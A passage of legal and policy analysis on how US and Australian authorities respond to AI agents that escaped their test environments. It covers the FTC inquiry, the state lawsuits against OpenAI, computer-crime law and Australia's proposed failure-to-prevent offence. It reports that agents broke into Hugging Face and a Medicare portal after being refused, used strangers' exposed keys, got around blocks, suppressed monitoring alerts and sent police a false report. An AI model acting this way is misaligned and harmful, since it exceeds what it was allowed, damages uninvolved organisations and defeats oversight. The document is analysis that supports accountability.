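The two organisations published their reports on the same day in November. Epoch's report proposed three minimum standards for testing firms. Neely (2026), a technology adviser, summarises them in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* as informed consent before the test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Trajectory had fallen short on the first two. It admitted running experiments without consent, and Neely notes that its oversight lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. A monitoring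 duty therefore has to include cover for absences.

Testers can get consent only when they know whose systems their agents may reach. Epoch could agree to the tests that began on 26 October, but nobody could have asked the companies that Claude broke into, because nobody expected Claude to leave the test. Epoch's consent also didn't cover the unrelated company whose service one of Trajectory's agents used to get around a block and read Epoch's public pages. Testers still need to isolate their agents to protect people who have not consented.

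The proposal has no legal force and comes from one organisation that was itself a target, but it can still influence what a court or regulator expects. The measures are now public and mostly cheap, and the later tests showed that a tester can get consent. A firm that ignores the measures will find it harder to argue that nobody had thought of them. If other testers adopt them, they will also become industry custom.

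Neely expects regulation to grow out of such reports, just as American workplace law later absorbed the private safety standards of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded from 1894. He thinks the two organisations were disciplined because each was certain the other would publish. That pressure depends on the victim noticing the intrusion. Epoch noticed, but the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not.

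## US investigations and lawsuits over AI agents

The FTC is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. California has sued OpenAI over its agents, and eight other states have sued it mainly over its chatbot, ChatGPT. As of November 2026, no court had ruled on any of the allegations, and the FTC had not accused any company of breaking the law.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
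|---|---|---|
| August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI demanding information and a halt to the tests in question |
| September | California | Formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, followed by a subpoena |
| 30 September | FTC | Confirmation of an industry-wide inquiry |
| 14 October | FTC | Subpoenas for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 14 October | Eight states | Suits against OpenAI, each in the state's own courts |
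| 26 October | FTC | Demand for testimony from Anthropic executives |
| 16 November | California | Suit against OpenAI |

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened its inquiry during the summer. The inquiry also includes METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can charge a company with unfair practices, which the documents about safeguards would help it show, or with deceptive claims, which the marketing materials would help it show.

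Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. It warned in its filing that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

### What the eight states allege

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, mainly over conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Some also object to OpenAI keeping data from underage users.

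Agent incidents are a smaller part of Iowa and Nebraska's claims against OpenAI. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the two states cite the Hugging Face attack and other agent incidents, along with a teenager's suicide and a fatal overdose, as evidence that OpenAI misleads customers about the safety of its products. A court could therefore rule for these states because of what ChatGPT told a child, without deciding whether OpenAI's test environment was adequate.

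States were bringing chatbot cases before any agent reached Hugging Face. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI also discussed the chatbot in its answer to the eight states, saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

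Arkansas makes the most far-reaching request about agents, asking the court to halt tests of advanced models "until adequate safeguards are implemented". An order with that wording would be as hard to enforce as the FTC's cancelled order against LabMD.

### California's complaint

California's suit, by contrast, is about agents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. OpenAI promised to provide information about the incident, but the state says it received little more than published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

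The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed its models' public safeguards for experiments, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak. These allegations concern what OpenAI knew and did before the attack, so the state is arguing that OpenAI failed to take enough care rather than that it is liable because of the outcome.

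The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes, two accusations that require different proof. The state can prove what OpenAI knew if staff understood a warning and carried on, but if nobody noticed, the state has to show that a careful developer would have. OpenAI's own account gives some support to both accusations. Staff discovered the takeover of the package service before they resumed the tests, but OpenAI reports no response to the agents' use of strangers' keys in May.

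The complaint is less exact when it says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert led staff to stop the tests the day before the two companies worked out what had happened. Hugging Face had still discovered the break-in first.

The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. It is also hard to judge negligence from the total without the dates, because incidents before July would show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones would show how well its repairs worked.

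California sues under two general laws. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the maximum would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, a total the trial judge had calculated by counting misleading marketing communications individually. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and either could cost the company more than a penalty for each incident.

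The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison similar to Hand's. The claim does not require a purchase from OpenAI. California must show a danger to the public rather than to one company, so it argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI's best answer would be evidence that its new isolation works.

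A nuisance claim may also require more proof of knowledge than a negligence claim. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for lead paint in homes, relying on their actual knowledge of the hazard when they promoted the paint. If courts apply that rule to AI tests, the state will have to show that OpenAI ignored warnings rather than merely missed them.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in California over the attack. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private party must have lost money or property because of the practice, but the attorney general does not have to show a loss.

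### Who counts as an injured consumer

The FTC has no public nuisance claim, but it can call a containment breach unfair under Section 5 if it shows substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. National Law Review suggests the inquiry could test whether a developer acts unfairly by "inadequately containing an agent capable of foreseeable cyber harm". Consumer injury is difficult to show because the direct victim is usually a company or a government.

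The FTC could argue that Hugging Face was a consumer. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal judge in Illinois accepted that small businesses and nonprofits that had leased telephone equipment could be consumers under the FTC Act. But those organizations were customers in the transactions at issue. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in, so the FTC would have to extend the judge's reasoning a long way.

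The FTC has a better argument if it focuses on the people whose data the agents reached, who need not be the developer's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the defendant ran a website where users could create cheques, but it did not properly check that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters drew cheques on the accounts of people who had never dealt with the company. A federal appeals court held that Neovi had caused the injury, even though criminals had started each fraud, because the harm was a predictable result of how it ran the service. The court also counted as injury the time victims spent getting their money back. A developer whose agents enter a stranger's database is even closer to the harm than Neovi was, since it runs the agents itself.

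The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial. In *Wyndham* it could point to millions of dollars in fraud losses. OpenAI's agents took private code and data from Hugging Face, but there are no public reports of consumers losing money as a result. This situation is closer to *LabMD*, where the FTC treated the disclosure of medical data as an injury in itself. The appeals court did not rule on that view.

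Some other incidents give the FTC a stronger basis for a case. California alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The patients would be the ones injured, so it would not matter that a government ran the databases. It also might not matter that the patients live abroad, because since 2006 the FTC Act has covered injuries to foreigners if material conduct took place in the United States. By contrast, when one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, it wasted officers' time, but it is hard to identify a consumer who suffered substantial harm.

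Section 5 also covers injury that is merely likely. The appeals court that later cancelled the LabMD order had already suspended it in 2016, when it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low probability. The FTC might answer by assessing the practice as a whole. Suppose that one loss of control in 50 exposes sensitive personal data. A single incident then has a 2% chance of doing so, which few people would call likely. Over 80 independent incidents, the chance of at least one exposure is

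1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸⁰ ≈ 80%

The 2% figure is invented, and the FTC would need the developer's records to estimate the real one. But the statute refers to "acts or practices", which gives the agency a good reason to consider the whole series of tests rather than just one.

The other two elements are easier. People whose data is in a third party's database cannot protect themselves from an agent they have never heard of, although users who posted their access keys in public could have avoided some of the harm. On benefits, the FTC could accept that consumers gain when a developer discovers before a release that its model can hack. It would compare the test as run with the same test in a properly isolated environment, where most of that benefit would remain.

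A developer could argue that expensive isolation hurts competition, which the statute also protects. National Law Review warns that requiring safeguards may strengthen the largest AI companies, because smaller ones struggle to pay for them. That concern is reasonable for several layers of isolation and constant monitoring, but it doesn't justify skipping a cheap check of whether a test can reach the internet.

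### Safety claims and the SolarWinds case

The FTC can bring a deception charge without proving injury. It would have to show that a developer made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It would not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive them.

Materiality could be hard to show when the claims concern internal tests. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI isolates an unreleased model. A bank about to let OpenAI's agents into its own network has more reason to care, because the claims suggest how well OpenAI controls its systems.

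California's complaint alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to prevent real damage. The wording of each promise will matter. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover its hacking tests before the attack, so a claim that it monitored every experiment would have been false, but a claim that it used monitoring to reduce risk would probably have been true.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, tested this kind of argument in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security for fraud. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, and as many as 18,000 customers had downloaded them.

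In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of *SEC v. SolarWinds*. He allowed the SEC to pursue its claims about the "Security Statement" on the company's website, which said SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access. According to the SEC, staff knew this was untrue. One password was "solarwinds123", and many employees had administrator rights.

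The judge rejected the claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases because their general praise of the company's security was too vague for investors to rely on. He also found the risk warnings in its filings adequate. He wrote that the SEC's criticism of how SolarWinds first described the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation". The SEC had also argued that weak security violated a duty to keep sound "internal accounting controls". He held that this duty concerns financial accounting, so the SEC could not use it to regulate cybersecurity in general.

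In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case and gave up the right to bring it again, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The 2024 ruling determined only which claims could survive an early challenge. The SEC said its decision to drop the case did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

The ruling suggests that an AI developer faces much more legal risk from a specific claim, such as "our hacking tests have no internet access", than from a general one, such as "we take safety seriously". The FTC and California would also have an easier task than the SEC had, because they do not have to prove fraudulent intent or recklessness. California's SB 53 specifically prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

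Deception cases may encourage developers to disclose less. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A candid report about a weakness can help prove that an earlier promise was false, even though the report itself is not deceptive. Courts can discourage disclosure less by asking what the company knew when it made the promise. Rules that require developers to report incidents would do more, because staying silent would no longer be safer for them.

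### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

A person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did would very probably have committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents had no authorisation and took data, but prosecutors cannot charge an agent, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

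In 1986, Congress changed the statute's original "knowingly" to "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish intentional intrusions "rather than mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". A containment failure will usually be unintentional in this sense.

The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. He said he had not meant to do any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the unauthorised access. Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its agents to break into programs it had set up for the purpose, and it could authorise that access.

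A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI knew a breach would happen. Criminal law often treats a person who is practically certain of a result as knowing it, and a developer that runs enough tests can be practically certain of at least one breach. But the developer does not know which run will fail or whose computer the agent will enter, and knowing that a breach will happen is not the same as wanting it. The argument fits California's hacking statute better, because that statute generally requires that the defendant "knowingly" accessed the computer. A court would still have to accept that a company accesses a computer when its agent does so against the company's wishes.

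Combining what different employees knew might show that the company had been warned, but not that anyone intended the intrusion. Failing to monitor the tests would not be enough either, because courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only when the defendant believed that something was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. The case would be much stronger if staff had watched an agent enter another company's system and let it continue.

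Hugging Face would have similar trouble if it sued under the federal statute. Victims can claim damages for some violations, but they must prove the same intent, and the statute bars claims for negligent software design. Negligence and consumer protection law fit a containment breach better because they let a court judge the developer's precautions without proof that anyone meant to break in.

### Ferguson's view and the developers' replies

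FTC chair Andrew Ferguson regards AI systems as tools for which companies are responsible. He told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, according to Infobae. He also said that reviews of the logs had shown AI systems carrying out instructions rather than acting on their own. Ferguson co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

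According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI instead called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Ferguson's description fits some of Anthropic's incidents better, since Claude was pursuing its assigned task over an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents went well beyond theirs.

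The disagreement matters for criminal intent, but much less for reasonable care. A company that runs a dangerous tool has to guard against both bad instructions and the tool's failure to follow good ones. California agrees with Ferguson about who is responsible, but does not rely on his account of the logs. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems because, in its view, OpenAI could have foreseen what its agents would do.

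After California sued, OpenAI said the state was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This complaint of unequal treatment may be premature, since Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The argument is also a weak defence, because a court can find that a whole industry took too little care. It could still help OpenAI on foreseeability, because most of the other developers' incidents became public only after July and so do not show what OpenAI should have known before then.

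OpenAI also points to the steps it has taken since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. California's rules of evidence give the company some protection. A court cannot treat safety measures taken after an event as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The state can still use those measures as evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that better isolation was impossible.

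On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on advanced AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards. Those decisions make it harder for either company to argue that a pause is impractical, but they do not show what a pause in early July would have cost OpenAI.

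## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. California has taken OpenAI to court over its agents, but Australian police never opened an investigation. The Australian government instead plans to create an AI safety regulator, and it is considering a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

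### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had trouble finding the figures and tried, but failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site refused some requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

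*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs much of what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Canberra) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in |
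| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach, nine days after the email |
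| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and Australian officials say the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

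The credentials are the most worrying item because someone may be able to use them elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Services Australia therefore started its investigation with a description that OpenAI had to correct less than three weeks later.

OpenAI's agents also contacted systems at three other public bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called those contacts "entirely normal" in September, according to Information Age. OpenAI later gave a less reassuring account, saying its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. The company says it is unclear how much of the information involved should have been accessible.

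### Why no prosecution followed

Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. By November the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the police saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

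The police statement does not settle that question, but the law would have made a prosecution difficult. Under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended this. A company can be responsible for crimes by its employees and agents, but the Code uses "agent" in the old legal sense of a person who acts for somebody else, which does not include software.

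Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no current offence covers harm by an AI system "without human intent or negligence". Singh describes the gap accurately but leaves out the many cases in which somebody was negligent, and the proposed offence would apply mostly to those.

### The review and the planned regulator

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out a rapid review of the incident with Australia's cyber and AI safety agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

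Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendations that concern developers. Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 concerns protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses promptly. Recommendation 8 is about criminal law. It asks officials to consider two options, which the government could combine:

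- criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", and
- a standalone offence for a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The government accepted a recommendation to consider an offence, which does not commit it to creating one. Some coverage has made this unclear, including HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, whose title treats the penalties as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review also did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one.

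The government has committed itself more firmly to a regulator. Ministers say that a bill planned for 2027 will bind "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Frontier companies are those that develop the most capable models. They would have to

- keep their models secure from the first training run through to public use,
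- look for serious dangers in those models and deal with them,
- tell the government quickly about incidents,
- let outside experts test the models,
- publish their safety and security frameworks, and
- keep up with changes to the standards.

The regulator could seek significant penalties, though ministers have not said how large. The security duty would cover every stage of development, including internal training runs like the one in June, which never involved a product on sale. The regulator could also enforce the duty before anything went wrong, if it had enough skilled people to find the weaknesses. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job, according to Information Age.

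### Reporting a breach that nobody else has noticed

OpenAI took 55 days to find the break-in and another 29 to tell Services Australia. It explains the first delay by the way it found the activity, in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It has offered less of an excuse for the second delay. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better".

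No general rule required OpenAI to give notice of the breach. The duty that Australian Clinical Labs broke applies to organisations that hold personal information, but OpenAI was the intruder and the portal held totals rather than personal information. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

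A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have expired by 15 August. Even the 15 days that California allows for reportable incidents would have ended on 27 August. But a deadline that runs from discovery does not address the 55 days before it, and it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor. It should also name the office that must receive reports, since OpenAI's email went unread in a general inbox for over a day.

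A developer that reports a breach may be handing the regulator a case against itself. Suppose that its weak safeguards would earn it a penalty of A$20 million, and that if it keeps quiet there is a 10% chance of the breach coming to light. Reporting costs A$20 million and silence costs an average of A$2 million. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the law would need an extra penalty for concealment of more than A$180 million:

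10% × (A$20 million + A$180 million) = A$20 million

Now suppose that the regulator may not use the report as evidence, and can prove its case by other means only 30% of the time. Reporting then costs A$6 million on average, and an extra penalty of just over A$40 million is enough:

10% × (A$20 million + A$40 million) = A$6 million

Australia already has "limited use" rules of this kind for some cyber incident reports, and a parliamentary committee on AI proposed extending them in its final report in November. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not use the information in a mandatory report to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently. The rule would be narrower than a safe harbour because it would protect only the report, not the company. The committee also wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside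 the laboratories, which would raise the 10% in the example and make not reporting riskier.

British MPs have found a similar gap. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards.

### How failure-to-prevent offences work

The offence in recommendation 8 resembles one that Britain created to combat corporate bribery. British prosecutors had struggled to convict large companies because they generally had to show that someone very senior was personally guilty. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 removed that requirement. If a person associated with a company pays a bribe to win business for it, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

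| Offence | What has to happen first | What excuses the company | Who proves the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bribery Act, section 7 | An associated person bribes somebody to win business or an advantage for the company | Adequate procedures | The company |
| UK failure to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025 | An associated person commits fraud to benefit a large organisation or its clients | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | The organisation |
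| Australian failure to prevent foreign bribery, in force since September 2024 | An associate bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain | Adequate procedures | The company |
| Australian AI proposal | A model that the company is responsible for developing engages in harmful conduct | Reasonable steps to prevent the harm | Undecided |

In all four, a case depends on harm or wrongdoing having occurred, and the company's liability then depends on its safeguards. This differs from strict liability, under which even a careful company could be liable. It also differs from Privacy Principle 11.1, which an organisation can breach without being attacked. If two developers ran the same badly monitored agents for a year, only the one whose agent happened to harm somebody could face the new charge. If Australia adopts the offence, it will add a requirement of harm or wrongdoing to a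 test of safeguards, whereas commentators usually describe a shift in the opposite direction.

The bribery laws are hard to adapt to AI because they depend on a person intentionally committing a crime, usually for the company's benefit. An AI model cannot commit a crime, and OpenAI gained nothing from the Medicare files. Parliament would have to replace the crime with "harmful conduct", which no official text yet defines. A definition based on unauthorised access would cover thousands of trivial events, while one based on death or major damage would exclude nearly every containment breach so far.

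It is also unclear who would bear the burden of proof. Recommendation 8 seems to make the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, and Australian prosecutors normally have to prove every part beyond reasonable doubt. If Parliament copied the bribery laws instead, the developer would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that its steps were reasonable. A jury that thought it 70% likely that the developer had failed to take reasonable steps would have to acquit under the first rule and convict under the second.

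The argument for moving the burden of proof to the organisation is that it has the evidence, as the CJEU accepted in the Bulgarian case. This argument is weaker in a criminal trial, where the state can search for documents and a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages. The bribery laws reduce this problem because prosecutors must first prove a bribe, and bribery is plainly wrong. If the AI offence required prosecutors to prove only a minor intrusion, a conviction would depend mostly on the company failing to prove its defence.

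A British case suggests that juries may treat the defence harshly. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, argued that its modest controls were adequate for a firm of its size. A London jury convicted it in 2018, even though it had reported the bribery to the authorities itself. The jurors already knew that the controls had failed when they judged them, and hindsight bias is strongest in that situation.

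### The draft offence and the June events

Parliament is very unlikely to apply a new offence to past conduct, and Albanese would not say whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. Testing the incident against them still shows which issues would decide a case.

OpenAI clearly developed the model, but it is much less clear whether the conduct was harmful. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", and most of what the agent took was statistics. A prosecutor could point to the credentials, the files the agent wrote to the server and the cost of the investigation, but these would make the conduct harmful only under a broad definition of harm.

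In deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable steps, the court would have to disregard incidents that came after the Medicare breach, including the takeover of OpenAI's package service a week later and the attack on Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI's records of an earlier incident could count against it. On 13 May, another of its agents used a stranger's exposed key to search Hugging Face for a file. That closely resembles the Medicare breach, since in both cases an agent seeking information used access nobody had given it. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's staff had noticed the May incident or should have.

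OpenAI could fairly reply that a question about skin medicines gave it far less reason to expect hacking than ExploitGym did, and that it could not isolate the agent, which needed the internet to research public statistics. But OpenAI was running the model without the full safeguards of its public products, and it could have taken less restrictive measures than isolation. It could have limited the agent to reading pages, or set an alarm to go off if the agent began sending commands to the server after being refused. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That makes it hard to argue that such monitoring was impossible in June.

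On the public evidence, a civil case for lack of reasonable care looks credible, but a criminal conviction looks doubtful. The late notice would not help the prosecution much, because the agent had left the portal by August and telling the government sooner would not have prevented the intrusion. The delay could be punished only under a separate reporting duty.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea of an offence by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the offence, a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it never intended the break-in. It could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in, because a court would consider foreseeability when deciding which steps were reasonable. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that Michael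 Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, expects foreseeability and fault to be hard to prove.

### Whether the government had protected its portal

The same test applies to Services Australia, whose server executed instructions from an outsider. The portal was a legacy system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected open data site.

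The government seems to have known that old systems were a risk. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, which appears to predate the breach, warned agencies that advanced AI makes known flaws and legacy systems more dangerous. The advice included replacing or isolating old technology, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. Two years earlier, the national auditor had found the design of Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*.

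In the agency's favour, the loss it had to guard against was small. The portal held totals that researchers were mostly entitled to see, and it was separate from patients' claims. Under Hand's formula, an agency with a limited budget should protect the claims first. That defence depends on two facts the government has not published. If the stolen credentials worked on other systems, the possible loss was much larger than the portal's contents suggest. If the flaw was known and a patch was available, leaving it open was hard to justify on any budget. Marles says the unpublished review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place", but outsiders cannot check this.

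The agency's monitoring also deserves scrutiny. The agency seems to have learned of the June intrusion only from OpenAI's email in September, and it then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. That was faster than OpenAI's 29 days, but would have been far too slow if the agent had still been active.

None of this would excuse OpenAI, which released its agent onto an internet where badly maintained websites are common. The agency's carelessness might reduce any damages OpenAI owed, but it generally would not reduce criminal liability. The government's position is still uncomfortable, because its 2023 cyber strategy promised to "hold itself to the same standard it expects of industry", according to TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* The government has ordered a stocktake of weak systems by March 2027, but has proposed no penalty for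 agencies that leave them online.

### Foreign developers and other objections

OpenAI is an American company, so Australian police cannot collect its logs on their own authority. Obtaining evidence and collecting a fine would be harder than establishing jurisdiction. Australia's computer offences already cover some conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, and section 7 of the Bribery Act reaches foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain. The government's best leverage is access to its market, since a company that wants Australian customers has a reason to cooperate. The parliamentary committee also suggests that laboratories training models offshore could meet the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Neither approach would do much against a developer with no customers or assets in Australia, even though its agents could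 reach a Medicare server just as easily.

The government also wants AI companies to train models in Australia, and the threat of prosecution might deter them. Basing the offence on where the harm occurs would reduce that effect, because the same law would apply to companies that trained their models elsewhere.

Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compares the choice to workplace safety, where he says unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard can bring criminal charges. The Criminal Code gives a good reason to prefer this division, because it ordinarily treats negligence as criminal only if the conduct falls so far short of reasonable care, and creates so high a risk, that it merits punishment. A company could be convicted of failing to take "reasonable steps" for a much less serious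 failure.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues the opposite, that these companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. But recommendation 8 describes a failure by a company, which a court can fine but not imprison. The offence would not answer his objection unless Parliament extended it to executives, though a fine based on turnover might answer it. Australia's foreign bribery offence allows a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover when a court cannot value the benefit from the bribe.

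Developers can fairly object that they do not know which steps a jury would consider reasonable. The British and Australian bribery laws address this by requiring the government to publish guidance on prevention. The AI regulator could do the same, perhaps including a short list of minimum controls for any agent with internet access. Prosecutors could then charge only developers that ignored the list or their own warnings.

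A criminal offence could also undo the benefit of protected reporting. The committee's proposal deals with penalties that regulators impose, so Parliament would have to decide separately whether prosecutors could use a developer's report. If they could, lawyers would have a strong reason to advise a developer that found a breach like the one in June to say as little as the law allowed.

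## The proposal to make AI developers liable regardless of care

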